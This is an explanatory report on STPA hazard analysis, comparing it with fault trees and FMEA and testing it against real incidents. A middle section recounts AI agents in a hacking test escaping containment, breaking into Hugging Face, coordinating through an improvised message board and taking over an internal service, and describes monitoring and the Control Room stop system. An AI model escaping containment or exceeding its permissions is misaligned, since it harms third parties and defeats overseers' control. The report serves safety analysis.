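Neither method by itself shows how often a scenario will occur. The £100,000 is what the retailer loses if the coffee machine fault happens, whether that is every month or once a century. The PRA requires firms to assess likelihood as a separate duty. Banks can often use decades of market data for this, but the retailer may have no record of an agent ever misapplying a policy.

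The problem is harder still for a developer that might lose control of its own AI agents. Carlucci and colleagues considered estimating a probability for each step towards such a loss. They found that there is no established way to divide the process into steps, no catastrophe of this kind has happened yet, and tests of how AI models tend to behave are too immature to provide the probabilities.

Many useful decisions do not require a probability. The retailer could set its 50-minute limit on the whole response without one. It can test the limit by giving an over-broad policy to a copy of the system that handles no real money and timing how long the refunds continue. The test should begin just after one of the monitor's checks, because a fault that began just before a check could be caught quickly, and the system might pass by luck.

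For everyday monitoring, the retailer could also record how long the supervisor spends on each alert and warn a manager when the total delay approaches 50 minutes. The Basel Committee similarly recommends that banks use stress test results to inform their risk limits and contingency plans.

Sometimes a rough idea of the likelihood is enough. If the fault is equally likely to begin at any time, checking every 10 minutes instead of every hour cuts the average wait for detection from 30 minutes to five. This saves £25,000 each time the fault occurs. If the extra checks cost £500 a year, they pay for themselves even if the fault occurs only once in 50 years, provided they don't produce so many false alarms that the supervisor becomes slower to respond. A second supervisor who cost £40,000 a year and shortened each decision by 20 minutes would save £20,000 per fault, so the fault would have to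 occur twice a year to justify the salary.

Ranking the hazards requires more data. Nagaraj and Lee adapt a formula that banks use for bad loans. They calculate the expected harm from an AI agent by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how far the harm spreads. For the retailer, the severity is £100 a refund and the harm can spread to 1,000 refunds, but the probability is unknown. Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative figures in their examples and describe fitting the model to real data as the central open problem.

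The retailer could at least compare two hazards. Suppose the payment software sometimes pays a batch of refunds twice, at a cost of £5,000 each time. If a misapplied policy costs £100,000, double payments are the more expensive problem if they happen more than 20 times as often. The retailer's incident records might show whether they do, but a short record can be misleading. Even if policies were misapplied three times a year on average, about one year in 20 would pass without a case. So if the retailer recorded 30 double payments and no misapplied policies in its first year, it could not be confident that double payments were the more expensive problem.

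## Does it find more than fault trees and FMEA in direct comparisons?

Engineers have often compared STPA with fault tree analysis (FTA) and Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), but nobody seems to have tested it against reverse stress testing. In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas say that in the comparisons with FTA and FMEA, STPA found every causal scenario that the older methods found, plus many more, often involving software or no failure. They say it also took much less time and money. In some cases, they add, an accident had happened without the analysts knowing, and only STPA found its cause.

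They give no figures, only a footnote to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops, because they were writing a practical guide and left out references. Others have since repeated the claims. Slides from AVIATE (2024), an aviation research centre at the University of Illinois, describe the systems approach as "orders of magnitude less expensive". *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) says STPA is often considered a "superset" of the older methods, meaning it finds all the causes they find and others too.

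The superset claim is the easiest to disprove as a general rule, because one hazard that FMEA finds and STPA misses would be enough. It also matters most in practice, because if it were true, an organisation that used STPA could stop using FMEA.

### Twenty-one students, nine reports

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015), Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared STPA with fault trees and FMEA. They knew of no earlier controlled experiment on all three methods. They randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group analysed a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and the system that warns pilots of a possible collision, using a different method for each. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours to do the analysis. They did not know what the researchers expected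 to find.

Each group produced a list of safety requirements for the software. A requirement might be that the train doors must stay closed while the train is moving. The researchers calculated "recall" by dividing the number of requirements from one method by the total from all three. "Coverage" was the same calculation for types of requirement, such as those dealing with a missing input or a wrong output. The averages for the three systems were:

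| Method | Recall | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTA | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

The researchers grouped recall and coverage under "effectiveness", and every pair of methods differed significantly on it. The p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large, was 0.001 for STPA against FTA, 0.021 for STPA against FMEA, and 0.044 for FMEA against FTA. STPA also took significantly longer than either of the others. In questionnaires, the students rated STPA as more applicable than FMEA, but their ratings of how easy the methods were to understand or use did not differ significantly.

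These results support the claim that STPA finds more, but not that it is faster. The students needed 23% more time for STPA than for FMEA, so although STPA produced 36% more requirements, it produced only about 10% more per hour. Practice might make STPA faster, since 16 of the 21 students had no background in safety analysis. But the STPA groups used almost all of their two hours and might have found more with extra time.

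The experiment cannot settle the superset claim. The three recall figures add up to exactly 100%, but the sum would be higher if two methods had found the same requirement and the total had counted it once. So either no two methods found the same requirement, or the total includes duplicates. The first is hard to believe, because the groups all studied the same train door, and it would mean that STPA missed everything the other methods found. If the total includes duplicates, "recall" measures only how much each group wrote.

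Each group submitted one joint report per system, so the comparison of effectiveness depends on only nine reports, three for each method. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner acknowledge that they had few participants, that students may not represent professionals, and that the groups might have learned from earlier tasks or talked to each other. They also sorted the requirements into types partly with a scheme from Leveson's own book, which may have favoured STPA. Neither recall nor coverage measures whether a requirement was correct or important.

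### One car, two analysts

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) examined the hazards themselves more closely. They studied a car's collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. Sulaman had already analysed it with STPA for an earlier paper. Beer, who had 20 years of experience in industry, then carried out an FMEA from the same documents without looking at the earlier results. They estimated that the two analyses took about the same amount of time, though they did not measure it precisely.

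The STPA found 22 hazards and the FMEA found 21. The researchers matched the two lists and counted 30 different hazards. The numbers in this table come from the percentages they report, and one hazard can belong to several types.

| Type of hazard | Only STPA (11) | Both (11) | Only FMEA (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction between components | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Software | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Component failure | 6 | 9 | 6 |
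| Whole system | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's text gives slightly different totals, with nine hazards found only by STPA and 13 found by both. The totals differ because two broad STPA hazards each matched two narrower ones from the FMEA.

In this comparison, FMEA found eight hazards that STPA missed, including an attacker impersonating a measuring device and the car failing to switch from automatic to manual braking. FMEA also ranks hazards by multiplying scores from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. The braking hazard scored 80 out of 125, the joint highest in the analysis.

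FMEA found three of the five interaction hazards. STPA's clearest advantage was in finding hazards where the car brakes for no reason, which make up three of the 11 that only STPA found. FMEA can include this kind of hazard, and the paper uses a false activation of the brakes to explain what a failure mode is, but it is not in Beer's final list. An analyst who asks how a brake might fail may think first of a brake that does not work. In STPA, the analyst must also ask what happens if the system gives the command at the wrong moment.

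STPA also produced more detailed causes. Late communication appears as a cause of most of its hazards, whereas the FMEA identified communication problems for only some.

The totals depend on how the researchers matched the lists. Sulaman did the matching and Beer reviewed it, adding one match. Some decisions are debatable, such as counting "activation of auto brake fails" as a hazard that only FMEA found, although the STPA list includes a missing brake signal. More generous matching would reduce the number of hazards unique to each method.

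Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the methods gave similar results and complemented each other, since neither found every hazard. The overlap gives a rough idea of how many both analysts missed. If the double matches count once, the FMEA found 19 hazards, of which STPA also found 11, or 58%. If STPA found the same share of all the hazards that exist, the total would be:

22 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 38

That would leave about eight hazards that neither analyst found. The true number could be higher, because both analysts probably found the obvious hazards, or lower, if some hazards listed separately were the same.

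The study used only one analyst for each method, so it cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. It also barely tested STPA's strengths, because the system diagram had no managers or regulators. Neither analyst found a hazard caused by human error. The researchers attribute this to the system's limited human input, but the driver can ignore the warning or override the brakes.

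### The aviation authorities' verdict

Aviation regulators have since tried STPA themselves. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project with about 20 experts from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), its European and Brazilian counterparts (EASA and ANAC), the United Nations' aviation agency (ICAO) and NASA. More than 80% of participants had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment.

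The experts learned STPA and applied it to real systems that other teams had already analysed with standard methods. They compared their findings with the accepted conclusions, and only afterwards learned about safety problems that had emerged in use, which the earlier teams had not known about either. The experts reported finding real flaws in design, requirements and human interactions that the earlier teams had overlooked.

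This is a better test than comparing list lengths, but readers can't judge the result because the report omits how many flaws the experts found, how many they missed, how many of their concerns proved unfounded, and how long the work took. Its figures come from surveys of participants' opinions. All the participants said that STPA was better for identifying assumptions about human behaviour and automation, and every question had a majority of more than two-thirds. They recommended making STPA part of safety assessment.

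They also discussed the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor reading. Most participants believed STPA would catch the aircraft's automation and human factors problems more reliably than current methods.

This opinion is weak evidence because everyone already knew what had gone wrong. The discussion also ran longer than planned, and the organisers surveyed participants who had missed part of it. Thomas and Van Houdt mention regulators and industry groups that used STPA to identify the aircraft's weaknesses, some before receiving the accident investigators' findings. Those earlier analyses would be stronger evidence, but the report gives no details of them.

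The report is not independent of the method's developers either. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, and Van Houdt was one of the project's two sponsors at the FAA. They attribute all the findings to the participants, but people who have just worked to learn a method may be inclined to value it. The experts may also have searched unusually hard because they knew they were in an evaluation, whereas the earlier teams were doing ordinary work. The experts' answers do not represent their agencies' official positions, and the project did not include a full certification.

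An appendix summarises 60 earlier uses of STPA in aviation, many of them from the MIT workshops. None of the summaries describes a comparison in which STPA did worse. This could be because STPA always does better, or because people rarely present disappointing results at STPA workshops.

The appendix reports that the defence company L3Harris identified relevant hazards six times as fast with STPA as with standard methods. This conflicts with the Stuttgart result, but the figure comes from a company presentation, and the appendix does not explain how L3Harris measured it. Experience may account for some of the difference. Thomas and Van Houdt say an STPA team typically needs a qualified facilitator, usually someone with years of experience on large projects. An organisation without one would have to budget for one.

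### Whoever goes second finds more

In June 2014, Leveson and four colleagues compared STPA with ARP 4761, a set of recommended practices for assessing aircraft safety that includes fault trees and FMEA. They reanalysed its worked example, an aircraft's wheel brakes, with STPA. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's summary, STPA identified hazards that the standard process had omitted, particularly those involving software, people and operations.

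A month later, a participant on the System Safety mailing list pointed out that this was a comparison with a worked example. Such examples exist to teach a procedure, so they may be less thorough than an analysis of a real aircraft. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, Ladkin (2014) replied that redoing an example is a standard way to compare methods but warned against generalising too far from the result.

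Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University in Germany, had seen the same thing happen to STPA. In 2010, the computer scientist Daniel Jackson analysed an example from Leveson's book using Alloy, a language for describing software designs so that a computer can check them. He found things that STPA had missed. A member of Ladkin's group then tried another method and found things that Jackson seemed to have missed.

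Several authors, including Leveson, have redrawn the pressure tank fault tree from a well-known handbook, and Ladkin considers his own group's version more complete than theirs. So a second analysis may find more than the first because the method is better, the analyst is more careful, or someone has taken another look. STPA was the second analysis in many of the published comparisons.

Ladkin agreed that the older methods miss important hazards. In 2008, an Airbus A330 suddenly pitched near Learmonth in Australia, injuring people on board, because its flight computers had accepted false readings from a faulty unit. He thought the usual methods could not have identified this problem. He included STPA among the methods that aim to find all hazards, but he thought engineers could improve a great deal by adding a completeness check to FMEA and fault trees, without learning a new model of organisations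 and accidents.

No study described here compares STPA with these improved versions. If FMEA analysts had to check whether each command could come late or when it wasn't needed, they might find some of the hazards that now appear only in STPA.

### Does a longer list matter?

*Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), an independent review from the Finnish research centre VTT, found that practical experience with STPA had been very positive, but that few reports came from projects without a direct contribution from Leveson or her students.

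One of Teikari's examples shows why finding more hazards might not make a plant safer. For a 2012 thesis, Y. Song applied STPA to a shutdown system at Canada's Darlington nuclear plant. Engineers had already analysed the system with FMEA. STPA found more hazards, failure modes and causes, but none of the additions was particularly significant.

Teikari also describes a comparison by the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research organisation, in which analysts applied several methods to a real nuclear plant design. An accident had already happened at a plant of that design, but the analysts did not know about it. Only STPA identified a scenario for that accident. This is a strong result, because a single discovery can matter more than dozens of minor ones, but Teikari took it from *An STPA Primer*, which Leveson's group wrote.

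The choice of what to count can also determine in advance which method does better. In one comparison in Thomas and Van Houdt's appendix, separate expert teams analysed an unmanned aircraft that detects and avoids other traffic. One team used STPA and the other used functional hazard analysis, a standard method that starts from what each part of an aircraft is supposed to do. In four categories of unsafe coordination, functional hazard analysis missed 55% of the scenarios that STPA had identified. But this calculation counts only scenarios on STPA's list, so it can't show any that STPA missed. A fair calculation would combine both teams' scenarios and find the share that each team identified.

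Someone still has to judge which entries in a combined list matter. Suppose two teams analyse the retailer's refund operation, and the STPA team lists 40 scenarios and the FMEA team 25. Independent reviewers, who don't know which team wrote which scenario, decide that six of the STPA scenarios and five of the FMEA ones require a change to the system. Four of these scenarios appear on both lists. STPA's lead has fallen from 15 scenarios to one, and a retailer that used only STPA would miss one necessary change.

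### What carries over to AI

The comparisons above involve doors, brakes, aircraft and nuclear plants. None of the Stuttgart or collision avoidance results comes from a system described as using machine learning. The nearest equivalent for AI is *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), which applies both STPA and FMEA to the development of text-to-image models. Both methods gave the researchers a systematic way to find failures and hazards, even without detailed information about the model. This supports using either method but doesn't show that one is better.

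*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites a survey of machine learning researchers finding that STPA and FMEA could in principle help to assess AI risks, but says it was unclear whether anyone had used them in practice. Researchers have since published more STPA studies of AI, but nobody appears to have compared STPA with FMEA on an AI system in a controlled study with separate teams and equal time.

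FMEA may not be the right comparison for many AI developers. Mylius argues that STPA could provide better information for risk assessments than unstructured hazard analysis, in which people list dangers without a set method. STPA may well have a larger advantage over that than over FMEA, because any systematic method makes analysts consider cases they might otherwise skip. FMEA would do this too, so a developer that improved its results by adopting STPA could not assume that FMEA would have done worse.

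STPA's prompt to consider commands that come late or at the wrong moment is the advantage most likely to carry over to AI systems, because it depends on who controls what rather than on whether the controller is a brake computer or a language model. The car that brakes for no reason resembles an agent that issues a refund nobody is owed, and a delayed sensor signal resembles an alert that reaches the supervisor too late.

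It is less clear which method would find more hazards inside the AI model. FMEA analysts can draw on long experience of how valves and sensors break, but there is much less experience of how a new model may go wrong. This makes FMEA harder to apply, but it does not necessarily favour STPA, because STPA analysts also need to know what could make a model give a bad command.

The evidence therefore gives AI developers a reason to add STPA to their existing methods, but not to replace them with it. In the car study, analysts using only STPA would have missed up to eight of the 30 known hazards, including the attacker who imitates a measuring device. A bank that analysed its coding agent only with STPA could similarly overlook a forged message to its monitoring program, even though the handbook tells analysts to look for one.

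## Do its scenarios match incidents that have happened?

Checking whether scenarios resemble what later goes wrong requires comparing them with real incidents, not just seeing which of two methods produces more scenarios. So far people have mostly made this comparison after the incidents happened, when they already knew what to look for.

### Working back from a known loss

CAST, the companion method to STPA, analyses losses that have already happened. The analyst draws the same kind of control structure as in STPA but can use records and interviews. The analyst then asks what each controller was responsible for, what information it had at the time and why its decision seemed reasonable. At Moerdijk, for example, the analyst would ask why adding heat made sense to operators who could not see how fast the temperature was rising.

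The two methods also need different evidence, because an STPA scenario only has to be plausible, while a CAST explanation has to be true of one particular event. The CAST analyst's search is easier, but knowing the outcome can make a missed warning look more obvious than it was.

Google uses both methods on its online services. Its engineers describe a 2021 outage in an article for a magazine of USENIX, a computing association. Google gives its internal programs quotas of computing resources, and an automatic "rightsizer" reduces the quota of any program that consistently uses less. The rightsizer received a far too low usage figure for one critical service, so it calculated a quota well below what the service needed. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it never notified anyone. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage.

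The imaginary bank's 24-hour timer had the same weakness. Both delays were meant to protect the system, but they were useless because nobody was looking at what was being delayed. The engineers explain such cases with four conditions for control from W. R. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*: a controller needs a goal, a way to act, a model of the process and a way to observe it. Google's staff could have cancelled the reduction, but they had no way to observe that it was coming.

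The engineers also use the rightsizer to demonstrate STPA and say that a false usage figure quickly stood out as a danger. They do not say whether anyone identified that danger before the outage, so the example cannot count as a successful prediction.

### Google's four major incidents

Google first used STPA in 2020, according to slides from a 2025 USENIX conference. Mylius cites a 2021 account by Falzone and Thomas of a pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months (about five person-months if they worked half-time). Finding the defects they identified before the incidents happened "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents."

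But the claim is a judgement made after the incidents had happened. To prevent each one, the analysts would have had to find the defect without knowing about the incident, the engineers would have had to fix it in time, and the fix would have had to work. If each step had an 80% chance of success, all three would succeed about 51% of the time, and the expected number of incidents prevented would be about two of the four. Mylius does not report how many major incidents the system had in total, so it is unclear whether four is most of them or a small fraction.

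*The demon of the gaps*, a Surfing Complexity blog post on software reliability, questions this way of arguing more generally. Engineers often ask what share of past incidents a new tool would have prevented, then expect the same improvement in future. The post suggests treating reliability work as improving the odds rather than having a fixed effect.

Google later made larger claims. In the USENIX article, the engineers report that they spent a few engineer-weeks on each analysis, found hundreds of scenarios, and fixed them before they caused an outage. Klein (2025) says in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* that using the method at the design stage has prevented major incidents and, in one case, saved months of rework.

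These analyses did look for future problems, but once someone fixes a flaw, nobody can tell whether it would have caused an outage. Google could get better evidence by choosing at random which of several similar services to analyse first, then comparing their outages with those of the services not yet analysed.

### A week before OpenAI knew

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The tests ran without some of the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. They also gained access to accounts at other services.

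Reuters reconstructed the timeline from OpenAI's records. The agent tried to leave its test environment on 9 July and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, according to Engadget's summary of the Reuters report, *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*. OpenAI took a week to discover this. By then the threat was over and the FBI knew about it, as CTech also reports, citing Reuters, in *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*.

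The technical report that OpenAI published in August dates the escape to 8 July and describes several earlier warnings:

| Date in 2026 | Information that reached OpenAI | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
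| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service | Staff took the service offline and added restrictions; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had breached its systems | The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged other suspicious activity inside OpenAI | Staff began to investigate |
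| 20 July | Evidence linked OpenAI's agents to the breach | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

The reported week runs from the end of the intrusion to 20 July. Counted from its beginning, the delay was nine days.

The intrusion is a good fit for a hazard that Carlucci and colleagues had published a month earlier, in which an agent acts faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene. The agents went from running commands on one of Hugging Face's machines to administrator-level access in under 13 hours, while OpenAI took days to learn that anything had happened there.

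The hazard does not fit the June warning. Responders had traced the activity to its source 11 days before the July escape, so they had time to act. In Thomas's classification, this looks like a wrong decision despite correct feedback. The information also seems to have stopped partway up the organisation. Responders had identified the message board in June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know in early July that it existed or what the messages meant.

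After 13 July the problem was missing feedback, because OpenAI was monitoring its own systems and the damage was in someone else's. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it thought it might be a victim itself.

A CAST analyst would want to know why the on-call staff thought the test could continue. They may have lacked the authority to stop it, or seen similar alerts turn out to be harmless, or assumed that agents in a hacking test were bound to look suspicious. Each reason would call for a different remedy. OpenAI's report does not give the reason, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises the report for including essentially none of the employees' reasoning.

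The outside review does not fill this gap. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates exclude both the June decision and the week in which OpenAI did not know it was responsible. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

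### How OpenAI changed the loop

In July, OpenAI had lacked a way to observe the problem. In August, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tested its research environments and extended its monitoring. Feedback had improved by the September incident, when an alert came about 12 minutes after an agent first reached an outside chatbot, as Stan reports. However, the automatic stop failed, which left OpenAI without a reliable way to act on the alert.

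OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. In November, it described a different arrangement in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Training now takes place offline, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI also uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the containment, as it explains in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

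The monitoring system sends Control Room, the central stop system, the identity of a job that should stop. When that job next requests output from the model, the software checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores permissions, according to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate.

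Monitoring can now pause a job by itself when the risk is high enough, so it is a controller as well as a source of feedback. Control Room also "fails closed": if it breaks down or someone tampers with it, the jobs it covers get no output. This removes one way for a stop to fail, but a fault in Control Room could now halt all of OpenAI's frontier research. For a company worried about escaping agents, halting research by mistake is probably better than failing to stop an agent.

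The 35-second limit addresses the failure in September. It would have made almost no difference in July, because nobody decided to stop the agents until the intrusion was over. OpenAI's August rule on pausing after serious alerts might have helped more. The June alert was genuine, and the rule would have required staff to pause the test if they had treated the alert as serious.

### Why a match proves little

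The July incident fits Carlucci and colleagues' prediction but gives it little support, because late or missing feedback is part of almost every accident described so far, including the Moscow landing, the Moerdijk explosion and Google's outage. The comparison also relies on hindsight, as the aviation experts' verdict on the 737 MAX did.

A long list makes a match even easier. At least three more of the eight hazards fit July to some degree: the agents had more access than they needed, the safeguards did not match their abilities, and they interfered with a test meant to judge them. The same analysis contains 22 unsafe control actions. If each had a 10% chance of loosely fitting an incident picked at random, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one match would be:

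1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90

So nine incidents in 10 would appear to confirm the analysis even if it contained no special insight.

The match is also incomplete. Carlucci and colleagues studied a coding agent that works for the company's engineers, whereas the July agents were taking a test with safeguards turned off. All six losses in their analysis are losses to the developer, but the main victim in July was another company.

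OpenAI also made a retrospective claim, with better evidence than Google's. It took the automatic reviewer that checks agents' actions in its coding product and ran it on records from the incident. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This tests a real safeguard on real records, but it does not show how often the reviewer would flag harmless actions. A flag also does not guarantee a stop, as the decision on 27 June showed.

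### Scenarios written down beforehand

A fairer test would use scenarios that analysts recorded before the incidents, and a few of these exist. Mylius published an STPA of an internal research agent in September 2025, ten months before the July incident. The table compares two entries from that analysis, and the speed hazard, with what happened.

| Scenario on record | July 2026 | September 2026 |
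|---|---|---|
| The safety team is slow to shut down an agent after it tries to leak data (Mylius) | Partial match: staff saw a warning in June but did not stop the test | Partial match: the stop came late, but the agent was seeking an answer, not known to be leaking data |
| An agent stores information in files to get around memory resets (Mylius) | Near match: agents left messages in shared storage, but for other agents | No match |
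| An agent acts faster than its overseers can detect and intervene (Carlucci and colleagues) | Matches the intrusion but not the June decision | Partial match: detection was fast, but the stop was slow |

The near match in the second row may be the most interesting, because few accidents involve anything like it. Whether it counts as a match depends heavily on the judge. A generous judge would say that Mylius had foreseen agents using storage to get around their isolation, while a strict one would say that he had missed the danger of agents cooperating. The September incident is also hard to judge. Both lists included a late stop, but none of the four causes that Carlucci and colleagues link to it is an automatic stop that fails.

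To reduce this freedom, the analysts could give an auditor a dated list of scenarios. Each entry would name the controller, the command, the circumstances and the cause, so that a judge could clearly say if it had not happened. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The list would fit naturally in such a document.

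The auditor would also decide in advance which incidents count, for example every one that OpenAI discloses over the next year. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes the incident reports that the company has begun publishing, including one about an internal model that exposed a researcher's access token. Counting every disclosed incident would prevent the analysts from choosing only those that suit their list.

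Other teams would write lists of the same length using FMEA or ordinary brainstorming, and judges would score all the lists without knowing which method produced them. If the STPA list matched 14 of 20 incidents and the brainstormed list matched 13, STPA would have added little. It would have added a good deal if the scores fell to seven for STPA and two for brainstorming when the judges also required the cause to match. The judges could also score the lists against incidents from an unrelated industry, because a list for AI agents that matched half of all hospital accidents would be too vague to be useful.

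Even then, companies could report only the incidents they notice, so incidents where feedback was worst may never be counted. And if a company reads a scenario and fixes the problem, the incident does not happen and the prediction looks wrong. The auditor could prevent this by keeping the list sealed, but withholding a serious warning for the sake of an experiment would be hard to defend.

It would be better to let the company act on the list and to count hazards as well as losses. Google's engineers point out that a system can remain in a hazardous state for weeks before any loss occurs, so counting hazards would give an auditor more events to score and more time to find them. The alert of 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face began, would then have counted.

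## How much depends on the analyst, and can language models help?

Comparing lists of scenarios would partly mean comparing the people who wrote them. STPA gives an analyst a fixed set of questions about each command, but the analyst decides which commands to ask about and when to stop looking for answers. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts with the same documents would draw different control structures and find different hazards. They present their own analysis as one defensible use of the method.

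### Where judgement enters

Even one team may not settle on a single list of losses. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), which introduced PHASE, lists four losses for the Dutch sepsis alarm: harm to an infant, wasted time, damage to the physician's reputation and a breach of privacy. Its supplementary guideline adds a fifth, loss of quality, and links it to every hazard. A loss that could follow from every hazard does not help decide which hazard to tackle first, so the shorter list may be better.

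Where to draw the system boundary is also a matter of judgement. For the text-to-image tool, the team drew one boundary around the processing of training data, starting from datasets that already existed. That boundary left out how the pictures were obtained, so an analyst working within it would not ask whether the artists had agreed.

The level of detail an analyst chooses can also affect what they find. The retailer's analyst drew the supervisor as a single box. If three people share the job in shifts, an alert might arrive just before one goes home, and each might assume that another is dealing with it. An analyst who drew the three shifts separately would probably ask about the handover, but one who drew a single box might not.

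Finally, the analyst has to decide when to stop. The PHASE guideline suggests four to six losses, two to six hazards and, for a first diagram, three or four controllers and controlled processes. It adds that an analyst can usually think of at least two to five scenarios for each unsafe control action. These figures keep a beginner's work manageable, but they don't depend on how many causes a particular unsafe control action has.

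Experienced analysts have to make similar choices because their time is limited. Rismani and colleagues identified six commands in the data-processing step and analysed four of them, which gave the 22 unsafe control actions. At the same rate, the other two would have added 11.

### A complete search of an incomplete diagram

A program can make sure that nobody skips a question. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that divides the work with a language model. The model proposes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. For every command, the program creates four empty entries, one for each type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each entry with an unsafe control action or a reason why that type does not apply.

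The researchers call this "completeness by construction", but it covers only the commands that the model put in the diagram. They ran five models on three systems: a car's emergency brakes, a medical infusion pump and an automatic landing controller for drones. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183, though both searches were complete by the researchers' definition. Unless the models marked many entries as not applicable, GPT-4o's diagrams had about 11 commands each and Claude's about 46.

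Some of the extra commands may be trivial or may split one command into several, so the longer list is not necessarily four times as good. But if a complete search finds everything that could go wrong with the pump, two complete searches of it can't differ this much.

Human analysts leave the same kind of gap. In their analysis of the sepsis alarm on the ward, Rismani and colleagues left out nurses and parents for simplicity, although they thought both would probably be involved. They therefore could not use the diagram to identify an unsafe control action in which a nurse silences an alarm and forgets to tell the physician.

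An analyst can also put a controller on the diagram but find no unsafe control actions for it, because it has been given no commands. In the analysis of the running insulin system, the patient appears as a human controller without commands, and all 17 unsafe control actions concern the algorithm, the pump or the glucose sensor. Yet a patient can disconnect the pump, or eat a large meal just after a dose. If the analyst had given the patient the command "disconnect the pump", they would have had to ask what happens if the patient does it at the wrong time or reconnects too late.

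The analyst has to look for a missing controller separately, because applying the four types more carefully will not reveal it. One way is to ask who sets the rules for each box on the diagram and who can overrule it. At the retailer, asking who sets the agent's rules leads the analyst to the policy team.

### Would two analysts agree?

The comparisons with older methods do not show how much an STPA analysis depends on the analyst, because in both the Stuttgart experiment and the car study only one group or analyst applied STPA to each system. To measure agreement, researchers would need several people to analyse the same system separately with the same method.

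They would also need a rule for deciding when two entries mean the same thing, and the choice of rule can greatly change the result. Tetteh and colleagues compared analyses by different language models. Their first program matched entries by their labels and reported total disagreement, because the models had given the same controllers different names. They replaced it with a program that counts shared words. Matching by meaning instead of shared words raised the measured agreement on losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints by 43 to 61 percentage points.

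Agreement between runs is also a poor guide to accuracy, because a model can make the same mistake every time, such as leaving out the nurse. When the researchers repeated the analyses with different random settings, most models produced a similar number of unsafe control actions each time, and one reproduced its counts exactly.

Carlucci and colleagues defend STPA by saying that all qualitative safety methods involve such judgements, and that STPA is meant to make them easier to inspect, not to remove them. Someone who disagrees with a diagram can point to the arrow they dispute. Rismani and colleagues similarly argue that requiring analysts to list losses first gives others a chance to object if one is left out.

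This is a good defence of choices that appear on paper, but it works less well for things the analyst never considered, because only a reader who knows the ward would notice that the nurses are missing from the diagram. The people who check a diagram should therefore include some who do the work it describes. Mylius answers the charge of subjectivity differently, arguing that expert judgement may be the best tool available when data are scarce and the possible harm is severe. That is a reason to use judgement rather than calculation, but it does not show that two experts would reach the same conclusions.

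Rismani and colleagues recommend using several analysts, deliberately chosen for their different backgrounds, and checking their lists against each other. Suppose each analyst has a 60% chance of including the retailer's policy team, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of three includes it is:

1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%

But if the analysts keep only what all three found, the chance falls to 0.6³, or about 22%. They should combine their lists and discuss the differences, instead of assuming that an entry is a mistake because only one person wrote it. The calculation depends on the analysts being independent, and three engineers from the same department might all forget the policy team for the same reason.

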